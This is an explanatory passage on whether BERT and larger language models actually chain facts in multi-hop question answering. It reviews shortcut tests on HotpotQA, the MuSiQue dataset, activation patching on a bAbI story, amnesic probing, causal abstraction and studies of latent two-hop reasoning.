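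Consistently correct answers on this task are therefore better evidence that a model combines facts than correct answers on HotpotQA are. To answer correctly about both Emily and Gertrude in the same story, a model has to use what kind of animal each of them is. Van Aken and colleagues found that most of BERT's bAbI errors came from other tasks, so their model probably does use this information. But it could combine the two facts in a single operation, and only experiments on its internal states can show whether it forms *wolf* as an intermediate answer.

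### From available shortcuts to the model's own route

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut just because one is available. A model that can read all ten paragraphs may follow the chain to the bonobo even though single-paragraph BERT answers without it. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so single-paragraph BERT's success is only weak evidence about how the other model works.

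This reply is effective against the single-paragraph results, the human study and the partial-input tests on bAbI. These show which questions someone can answer without the intended facts, so they describe the dataset. The experiments with ordered passages test what BERT can learn when it receives the chain, since Wang and colleagues trained a new model for each input.

The tests with false paragraphs, divided contexts and sub-questions do use models already trained on full HotpotQA questions. When an added paragraph about Delhi changes the answer from Mumbai to Delhi, it exposes a weakness in that particular model. Researchers must still infer how the model usually reaches its answer from its behaviour on altered inputs, and the alteration might itself change how the model answers. In all three kinds of test, though, models that could combine facts often behave as if they had not.

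The reply is also less convincing because fine-tuning rewards only the correct answer span. Questions that a model can answer by matching words therefore don't train it to link facts in a chain. We should expect at least some use of shortcuts unless there is evidence otherwise.

None of these tests used the HotpotQA model that van Aken and colleagues analysed, but all three would work on it. Researchers could add Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, then compare the original plots for questions whose answers stay the same with those for questions whose answers change. If the four phases are equally clear in both groups, they are not a sign that the model followed the chain. Single-paragraph BERT would be a better control. If its plots show the same four phases on bridge questions, a model can go through those phases without connecting two paragraphs.

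### Datasets that block shortcuts

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) explains with a simple calculation why a dataset should make shortcuts less accurate than following the chain. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets all *k* steps right with probability p^k. Its probability *r* of answering the last step without the earlier ones does not fall as the number of steps grows. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, following the chain works better than the shortcut for two steps, at 0.81, but worse for four, at about 0.66. A dataset encourages chaining only if *r* is below p^k, so adding hops can make the shortcut more attractive.

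MuSiQue's questions were made by joining questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. For instance, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Some questions in the dataset have three or four steps.

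The crucial step is to filter out questions with shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues took the second question of each pair, removed the name that links it to the first, and gave the question to Longformer, a Transformer for long texts, along with the correct paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the question if Longformer could still answer it well enough. They also discarded first questions that Longformer could answer without any paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, which suggests that few pairs of linked questions require both steps.

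Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, Trivedi and colleagues searched with the wording of all the single steps, leaving out the intermediate answers. This avoids the weakness of the bonobo question, because they also searched for paragraphs that compete with the one needed for the last step. They also made sure that no training question shares a single step, a step's answer or a step's paragraph with any test question.

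A model that reads one paragraph at a time scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. The best multi-hop model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 78.0 for people. On 2WikiMultihopQA, an earlier dataset whose questions also combine several facts, the scores were 79.8 and 83.2. The sharp fall in the single-paragraph model's score is evidence that MuSiQue requires hops. The larger gap between models and people is weaker evidence, because longer contexts and awkward wording also make questions harder.

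Even so, some shortcuts remain. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that 79.0% of second questions in the final validation set would pass the same filter again. By that standard, about a fifth of them still do not depend on the previous answer.

Researchers still use MuSiQue to evaluate current language models. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable development questions without showing them the individual steps, and separately tests them on 512 of those steps. This lets researchers compare performance on chains and on their parts, as Tang and colleagues did for HotpotQA. *ConRAG* (2026) describes another dataset in which some questions combine two facts into a single relation. If one fact names a person's father and a second names that man's father, the question asks for the person's paternal grandfather. The question doesn't mention the father, so a model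 has less wording to match.

Adding trainable weights to a language model's early layers has recently improved results on MuSiQue. These gains are hard to attribute to better use of the paragraphs, because a large model may have learned during pre-training who succeeded Sam Nujoma. MuSiQue's filter removed only first-hop questions that Longformer could answer from memory, and current models have memorized far more facts.

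A second version, MuSiQue-Full, partly protects against this. It pairs every question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps, and a model gets no credit for the pair unless it correctly identifies which one is answerable from the text. A model that relies on memory for the missing step would wrongly treat the copy as answerable. Trivedi and colleagues had used the same idea on HotpotQA, where it reduced the F1 that XLNet could achieve by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

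## Testing whether the model forms and uses an intermediate answer

Even on a dataset without shortcuts, correct answers would show only that a model combines the facts. To work out what Emily fears, a person first finds that Emily is a wolf and then that wolves fear cats, but a model could combine both sentences at once without the first step. To tell which happens, researchers have to change hidden states while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model used the intermediate answer.

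Researchers have done such experiments with BERT on word prediction and logical inference, and with generative language models on two-hop questions. They found that BERT does not always use information that a probe can detect, and that a small Transformer can learn to find the bridge entity and then use it to find the answer. These results make it plausible that van Aken and colleagues' models do the same, but they don't establish it.

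### What a two-hop path requires

The chain in the Emily story has two functions. The first gives a character's species, kind(Emily) = wolf, and the second gives what that species fears, fear(wolf) = cats. The answer is fear(kind(Emily)).

A network forms and uses an intermediate answer if three things are true. First, some hidden state represents *wolf* as Emily's species. Second, that representation comes from the sentence *Emily is a wolf*, so it changes to *mouse* if the sentence is changed to *Emily is a mouse*. Third, if a researcher replaces *wolf* with *mouse* only in the hidden state, the answer changes to *sheep*, which is what mice fear according to the text.

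Finding *wolf* in the hidden states is weak evidence on its own, because the word is in the story and a probe could read it even if the network had never connected it to Emily. Editing the sentence about Emily tests whether the answer depends on the first fact, but a network that combines both facts in one step would also pass. Replacing the intermediate answer is a stricter test because, to pass, the model must give the particular new answer determined by the second fact.

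### Patching the Emily story

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The experiment below is an illustration with invented numbers.

The researcher first runs the model on the original story, where it outputs *cats*, and then on a copy in which the sixth sentence is *Emily is a mouse*, where it outputs *sheep*. The two texts differ in one word, so if *wolf* and *mouse* are one token each, every other token keeps its position. During the second run, the researcher saves the hidden state of *mouse* in Emily's sentence at every layer. The researcher then runs the model on the original story again, but after layer *ℓ* replaces the state of *wolf* in Emily's sentence with the saved state from that layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This is repeated for each layer from 0 (the input vectors) to 12.

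A useful measure is D = log P(sheep) − log P(cats), where P adds up the start probabilities of every occurrence of the word. The answer flips when D rises above 0. The share of the full effect that the patch achieves is

R_ℓ = (D_ℓ − D_wolf) / (D_mouse − D_wolf).

If D is −6 in the wolf run, 6 in the mouse run and 3 after a patch at layer 4, then R_4 = (3 + 6) / 12 = 0.75, and the answer changes to *sheep*.

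Both ends of this curve are known in advance. At layer 0, the patch just changes the word, so R is 1. At layer 12, R is 0, because the span head scores *cats* and *sheep* from their own hidden states and no attention remains to carry the change to them. Any model that answers both stories correctly will therefore show an effect that disappears at some layer, whether or not it makes two hops. The layer where the effect disappears is more informative. If the patch stops working after layer 5, other tokens have by then received the information from *wolf* that the answer depends on.

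The sentence about Winona provides a control. The researcher changes *Winona is a wolf* to *Winona is a mouse* and copies that *mouse* into Winona's sentence instead. The answer should stay *cats* at every layer, which would rule out a shortcut, picking the most common answer. In the original story, two characters fear cats and two fear sheep. Turning either Emily or Winona into a mouse leaves one who fears cats and three who fear sheep, so a model using the shortcut would switch to *sheep* in both cases. A model that uses Emily's species should switch only when Emily changes.

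The next step is to look for the intermediate answer in words other than *wolf*. The researcher could copy the hidden state of *Emily* in the question from the mouse run into the original run. This has no effect at layer 0, because the word is the same in both runs. If the patch flips the answer at layers 5 to 8, the hidden state of *Emily* in the question contains information about her species by then.

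The copied state could still represent either *mouse* or *sheep*, since the network may already have worked out the answer. Copying the same state into a third story would distinguish the two. In this story Emily is still a wolf, but mice are afraid of wolves. The model should then answer *wolves* if the state represents *mouse*, and *sheep* if it represents *sheep*. Only *wolves* would be good evidence that the network forms an intermediate answer and then applies the second fact to it.

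Even if the patch has no effect, the model may still use the question's *Emily*. It might store *wolf* at both the *Emily* in the question and the *Emily* in the story, so replacing one would leave the other intact. Cui and colleagues saw similar compensation in BERT when blocking attention in single layers did far less damage than blocking it in all of them. The researcher would therefore have to patch several tokens together, including *Wolves*, *Mice* and *cats* in case the model combines the facts at the story's tokens.

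The patch might also change the answer just by disturbing the model, because it leaves some tokens carrying *wolf* and others *mouse*, a mixture that never occurs in training. The story has two possible wrong answers, *sheep* and *wolves*, so a random change of answer would match the prediction about half the time. If the answer changed at random in each of ten independent stories, all ten changes would match the predictions about once in 1,024 attempts.

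### Removing information from BERT

Deleting information is an alternative to replacing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the hidden states of pre-trained BERT-base and measured how well the model could still predict words.

The method starts with a linear probe, for instance one that predicts parts of speech. The probe's weights form a matrix *W*, and the method projects every hidden state onto the directions that don't affect the probe's output. If *P* is this projection and *H* is the matrix of hidden states, then WPH = 0, so this probe can no longer get any information from the projected states. A new probe may still succeed using other directions, so the method trains another one, removes its directions too, and repeats until a linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

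Removing many directions damages any representation, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss came mostly from the property itself. The table shows results at the last layer, where BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time before any removal. This accuracy is high because the word was visible in the input.

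| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity categories | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
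| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicts words slightly better without this information. BERT does use entity categories, since removing them lowers its word-prediction accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not indicate how much the model relies on a property. Probe accuracy and reliance were almost uncorrelated across six properties, though six are too few to establish that they are unrelated.

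The result for grammatical dependencies is weaker than it looks. Removing the 738 directions that encode them lowers the score by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowers it by 82, because only 30 directions are left in either case. Most of the drop would occur whatever the removed directions contained.

The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end hurt predictions most at layer 6, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its top ones. When the word was visible, removing parts of speech hurt predictions most at layer 11, although a probe could read them with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech first in BERT's order of processing. Evidently, a property can be easy to read in early layers but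 affect the output most in much later ones.

The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers can rebuild some of it. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Elazar and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting the results as causal.

In the Emily story, a researcher could use the same procedure to remove the species from the model's representation of *Emily* in the question, then compare the damage with that from removing random directions. A large difference would show that the model needs the species there. But only replacing *wolf* with *mouse* can test whether the second fact determines the answer, because removing *wolf* doesn't lead us to expect any particular new answer.

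### Comparing BERT with an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns the replacement test into a general method. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to start with an algorithm that might describe what a network does, match the algorithm's variables to locations in the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching location.

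Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first computes *S* = x + y and then *S* + z. To test whether a hidden state holds *S*, they copy that state from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If it does, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The algorithm describes the network if such copying changes the output as predicted for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable. In the Emily story, the intermediate variable would be her species.

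Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base fine-tuned on MQNLI, a set of generated sentence pairs in which, for example, one sentence is about "every baker" and the other about "no angry baker". The model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct labels were produced by an algorithm that works through the sentences phrase by phrase, so BERT might have learned a similar algorithm. BERT scored 88.5% on a difficult test split, compared with 46.3% for an older recurrent network.

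The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and copied hidden states between all pairs, about a million interventions for each location. They compared each result with the algorithm's output after the same change to its variable. For almost all the intermediate variables, they found a location in BERT that behaved like the variable on a substantial subset of the examples. The subsets for the recurrent network were much smaller. For the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, the best location was layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

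They also trained probes to read this relation. The probes succeeded at nearly all the locations tested, and control tasks did not change this result, but interventions succeeded at only a few. So although the network had used an intermediate result to solve a reasoning problem, probes could read that result in many places where changing it did not have the expected effect. A similar map for Emily's species would be much more informative than the probe curves of van Aken and colleagues.

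Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest subset of examples in which every pair passed in both directions and at least one intervention should change the output. Such subsets need careful interpretation because, when the algorithm predicts no change, even a hidden state with no influence on the output passes. In the Emily story, copying a state from one wolf story to another should leave *cats* as the answer, so success there proves little. A better measure counts only swaps that should change the answer, as the researchers did in their map of locations.

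A match is also easier to find when researchers choose the location and the examples after seeing the results. An earlier study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), considered 36 locations in BERT, picked the most promising one after a random sample of interventions, and then searched for subsets of examples on which BERT behaved like the algorithm. The four subsets it reports contain 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Testing the chosen location on new examples would show whether the match is only a result of the search.

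Another limit is that researchers choose how hidden states correspond to variables. Geiger and colleagues copied whole hidden states, which leaves little freedom in this choice. But suppose a researcher could use any function, however complicated, to translate between states and variables. If every story produces a different set of states at some layer, the function could identify the story from them, compute Emily's species, and replace the states with those from a story that has the desired answer. The experiment would then succeed for any network that answers the stories correctly, because the function itself would compute the intermediate answer. Restricting the function to simple forms reduces this danger, and running the same search on an untrained network would show how well the search can do without a trained model.

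### Attributions tested on altered HotpotQA questions

Changing the text is a less direct test than changing the hidden states, but it works on real HotpotQA questions. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) examined whether attribution scores for a question predict how the model will answer altered versions of it. They used a RoBERTa model with an F1 of 77.2 on HotpotQA with distractors.

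In one example, the answer is "yes" because two films are both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of *documentary*, which suggests that the model compared them. When the researchers replaced one or both with *romance*, the model still answered "yes" every time, so it had not compared them in the way the scores suggested.

Ye and colleagues tested 50 yes/no questions like this, making four versions of each text. They added up the attribution on the words to be compared and predicted that the answer would change if the sum exceeded a threshold. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 52% of the time. Predictions based on integrated gradients were right 72% of the time, and those based on the best method 84%. The best method scores connections between pairs of tokens instead of single words. It scales the attention weights of one layer at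 a time from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way.

For bridge questions, Ye and colleagues wrote sentences that answer the main part of the question but ignore the rest. One question asks which government position a certain woman held, and the model originally took its answer from a sentence about a United States ambassador. After they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered "United States secretary" instead, although the question was about a different woman. A model that first identified the woman should have ignored the added sentence. They expected the model to be misled more often when a larger share of the attribution on the question went to its main part. On 50 such questions, the best method predicted the outcome correctly 78% of the time, compared with 72% for integrated gradients and 66% for the model's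 confidence alone.

These figures use the threshold that worked best on the same 50 questions, so accuracy on new questions would probably be lower. The best method's 78% is one question ahead of another method's 76%. Attributions also could not predict some failures. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model favoured certain positions, but no attribution method indicated this.

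The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa do not show whether a BERT model fine-tuned for multi-hop questions forms and uses a bridge entity, because none of them intervened on the hidden states of such a model. Elazar and colleagues changed hidden states but studied word prediction. Geiger and colleagues found intermediate results, but in a model for logical inference. Ye and colleagues studied HotpotQA but changed only the text.

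### Generative models that recall both facts

Studies of generative language models have tested this question more directly, though often by giving the model a two-hop question without a text, so that it has to recall both facts from training. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, does not appear in the prompt.

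To test the first hop, researchers applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at the end of *the singer of 'Superstition'* to get a probability for the first token of *Stevie Wonder*. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and measured that probability again. If the model recalls the singer, the probability should be higher for "Superstition". To test the second hop, they changed the hidden state to make *Stevie Wonder* more probable and checked whether the model's completion of "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

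Across 45,595 prompts, the first test succeeded about 70% of the time and the second about 60%, compared with 50% by chance for each. Both succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Unrelated tests with these success rates would both succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the averages do not suggest that prompts with a successful first hop are more likely to have a successful second one. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question, with both tests succeeding in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

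Timing may be part of the reason. In the smallest model, the first-hop test succeeded most often at layer 31, the last of its 32 layers counting from 0. If the bridge entity appears only there, no layer remains in which the following words could use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and that the model got better at multi-hop questions. The improvement suggests that the information was present but appeared after the layers that could have used it.

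Whether a model can combine recalled facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts, such as who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. They could combine two facts that had appeared in the same training document, even when unrelated sentences separated them. Facts about other people made this harder, but with three of them accuracy was still above chance. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did not learn to combine them. This obstacle does not apply to BERT on bAbI, because BERT receives all the facts together in the input text.

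### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a network works through the hops one after another, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, using questions of two to four hops that the models answered correctly. They copied a hidden state into a prompt, had the model describe whatever was in that position, and searched the generated text for the entities' names.

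On two-hop questions, Llama3 showed the expected order: the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the person or thing the question starts from, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable first, at layer 4.2 on average, followed by the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion and argue that the model does not work through the hops strictly in sequence. They think that the wording of the question lets the model recall likely answers early, and that later layers select one of them.

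An answer that is readable early may still not determine the output. Corrupting the early hidden states at the end of the question made GPT-J's answers considerably worse, but it harmed Llama3's answers much less than corrupting the states at the start of the chain did. In Llama3, the four-hop answer appeared, on average, before the first bridge entity. This early answer may therefore be a guess that contributes little to the output, which may depend mostly on a slower chain.

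Written reasoning does not establish the order either. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three language models write out their steps on two-hop questions and used probes to check whether the models represented the bridge entity internally. In 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, the written steps named a bridge entity that the probes did not detect. The probes read only two positions, so they could have missed an entity represented elsewhere. Still, an explanation that names *wolf* does not prove that the model used *wolf* to reach *cats*.

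### Generative models that read both facts

The closest comparison to BERT comes from studies that supply the facts in the text. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of facts, such as that A is the father of B and B is the father of C. The models could identify A as C's grandfather, but when the text also contained a second pair of facts about other people, they guessed between the two possible answers.

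To study the cause, the researchers trained a Transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer on strings of symbols. Each string contained five two-hop chains followed by the starting symbol of one of them, and the model had to name the symbol at the end of that chain. Over about the first 400 training steps, it learned to choose one of the five end symbols at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

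The network improved its guesses by learning to exclude the bridge entities. A bridge entity ends the first fact in a chain and starts the second. The network gave each symbol a positive score for ending a fact and a negative score for starting one, so the bridge entities' scores cancelled out and only the ends of chains kept a positive score. In this phase, the network used both facts of every chain without identifying the bridge entity for the question it was answering. A BERT model that worked this way would narrow the Emily story down to a few feared animals and then guess.

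After the change, the network worked in sequence. In the first layer, the second symbol of each fact took in the first, so *wolf* would carry *Emily*. In the second layer, the question symbol attended to the symbol that carried a match for it, which was the bridge entity, and copied it. In the third, it used the bridge entity to attend to the answer in the same way. Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. It needs one layer per hop plus one, or three for the Emily story. A more efficient method exists in theory, but the network did not learn it.

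This is the clearest example of a two-hop path here, because the question token carries the bridge entity, which the network then uses for the next search. But the network is tiny and was trained only for this task. Guo and colleagues also found that a few steps of fine-tuning enabled large models to ignore the distracting chains, and they consider this strong evidence that the same mechanism operates in those models. Better answers after fine-tuning fit that explanation, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

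*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* examined longer chains in large models. For example, a program might set K to *apple*, B to K and D to B, and the model would then have to give the value of D. The thirteen standard models tested could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 such lines. Training 65,537 added weights at one layer of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

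*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early* describes a different way of combining facts. The model passes information about which chain a line belongs to from each line of a program to the next, so it has largely resolved the program's references before using them to answer the question. When the researchers stopped each line from attending to the line it refers to in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines fell to about 50%, which is chance for two chains. Doing the same in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher. These results support both the connection between lines and its importance in layers 14 to 22.

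On MuSiQue, adding weights to early layers still helps more than adding the same kind of weights to late layers, with gains of 11.0 points in Qwen3-8B, 10.6 in OLMo-3-7B and 20.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models received only the supporting paragraphs in this test, so the gains do not come from rejecting distractors. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early* treats the gains as evidence about where to change a model and does not claim that the relay produces the answers on MuSiQue.

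### What carries over to BERT

BERT-base has 12 layers, and a sequential query needs only three for two hops, so the model should have enough layers to follow the chain. The three-layer network learned its method from texts full of competing chains, which bAbI's stories also contain. Training on these stories encourages BERT to identify Emily's species, unless the simulator's patterns provide an easier way to answer.

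Patching only *Emily* in the question would detect the sequential query but could miss the relay, in which the model first combines the facts at the story's tokens. Patching those tokens could reveal the relay.

Layer numbers and token positions do not transfer from generative models to BERT. In generative models, a token can draw only on earlier ones, which is why the model has to combine a program's lines before the question arrives. In BERT, the question comes first, but its tokens can still draw on the story, and every sentence can use the question from the first layer onwards. The results on recalled facts transfer least to bAbI, because BERT could not have learned in pre-training that Emily is a wolf. They may be more relevant to HotpotQA, since BERT's training text included Wikipedia and the model might recall a bridge entity that it could also read in the text provided.

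The order in which entities become readable is a poor test of whether either kind of model uses an intermediate answer. In van Aken and colleagues' plots, the question's *Emily* comes close to *wolf* before *cats* separates from the other tokens, but *wolf* might still have had no effect on the answer. If *cats* had separated first, BERT might have guessed early and then confirmed the answer by following the chain.

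On bAbI, with about 50 tokens and 13 sets of hidden states, including the input vectors, the patching experiment would need only about 650 short runs per pair of stories to test every position separately. HotpotQA is harder because, after a bridge entity is replaced, the text usually lacks the fact about the new entity needed to answer the question. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs supply that fact. In one of them, Valencia Street Circuit has its headquarters in Delhi. A researcher could edit the paragraph about Sachin Warrier so that he worked for Valencia Street Circuit instead of Tata Consultancy Services, choosing names with the same number of tokens, and then copy the hidden states of the company's name from the edited run into the original run. If BERT follows the chain, the answer should change from Mumbai to Delhi.
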